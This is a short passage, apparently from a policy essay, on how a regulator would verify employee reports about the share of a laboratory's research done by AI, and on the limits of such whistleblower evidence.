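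The regulator would have to verify each employee's report by asking for logs and interviewing other staff, since the employee may see only one team's work or have a grievance against the company. If a laboratory has never measured how much of its research is done by AI, even well-protected employees may be able to say that a published description is misleading but not what the correct figure is.
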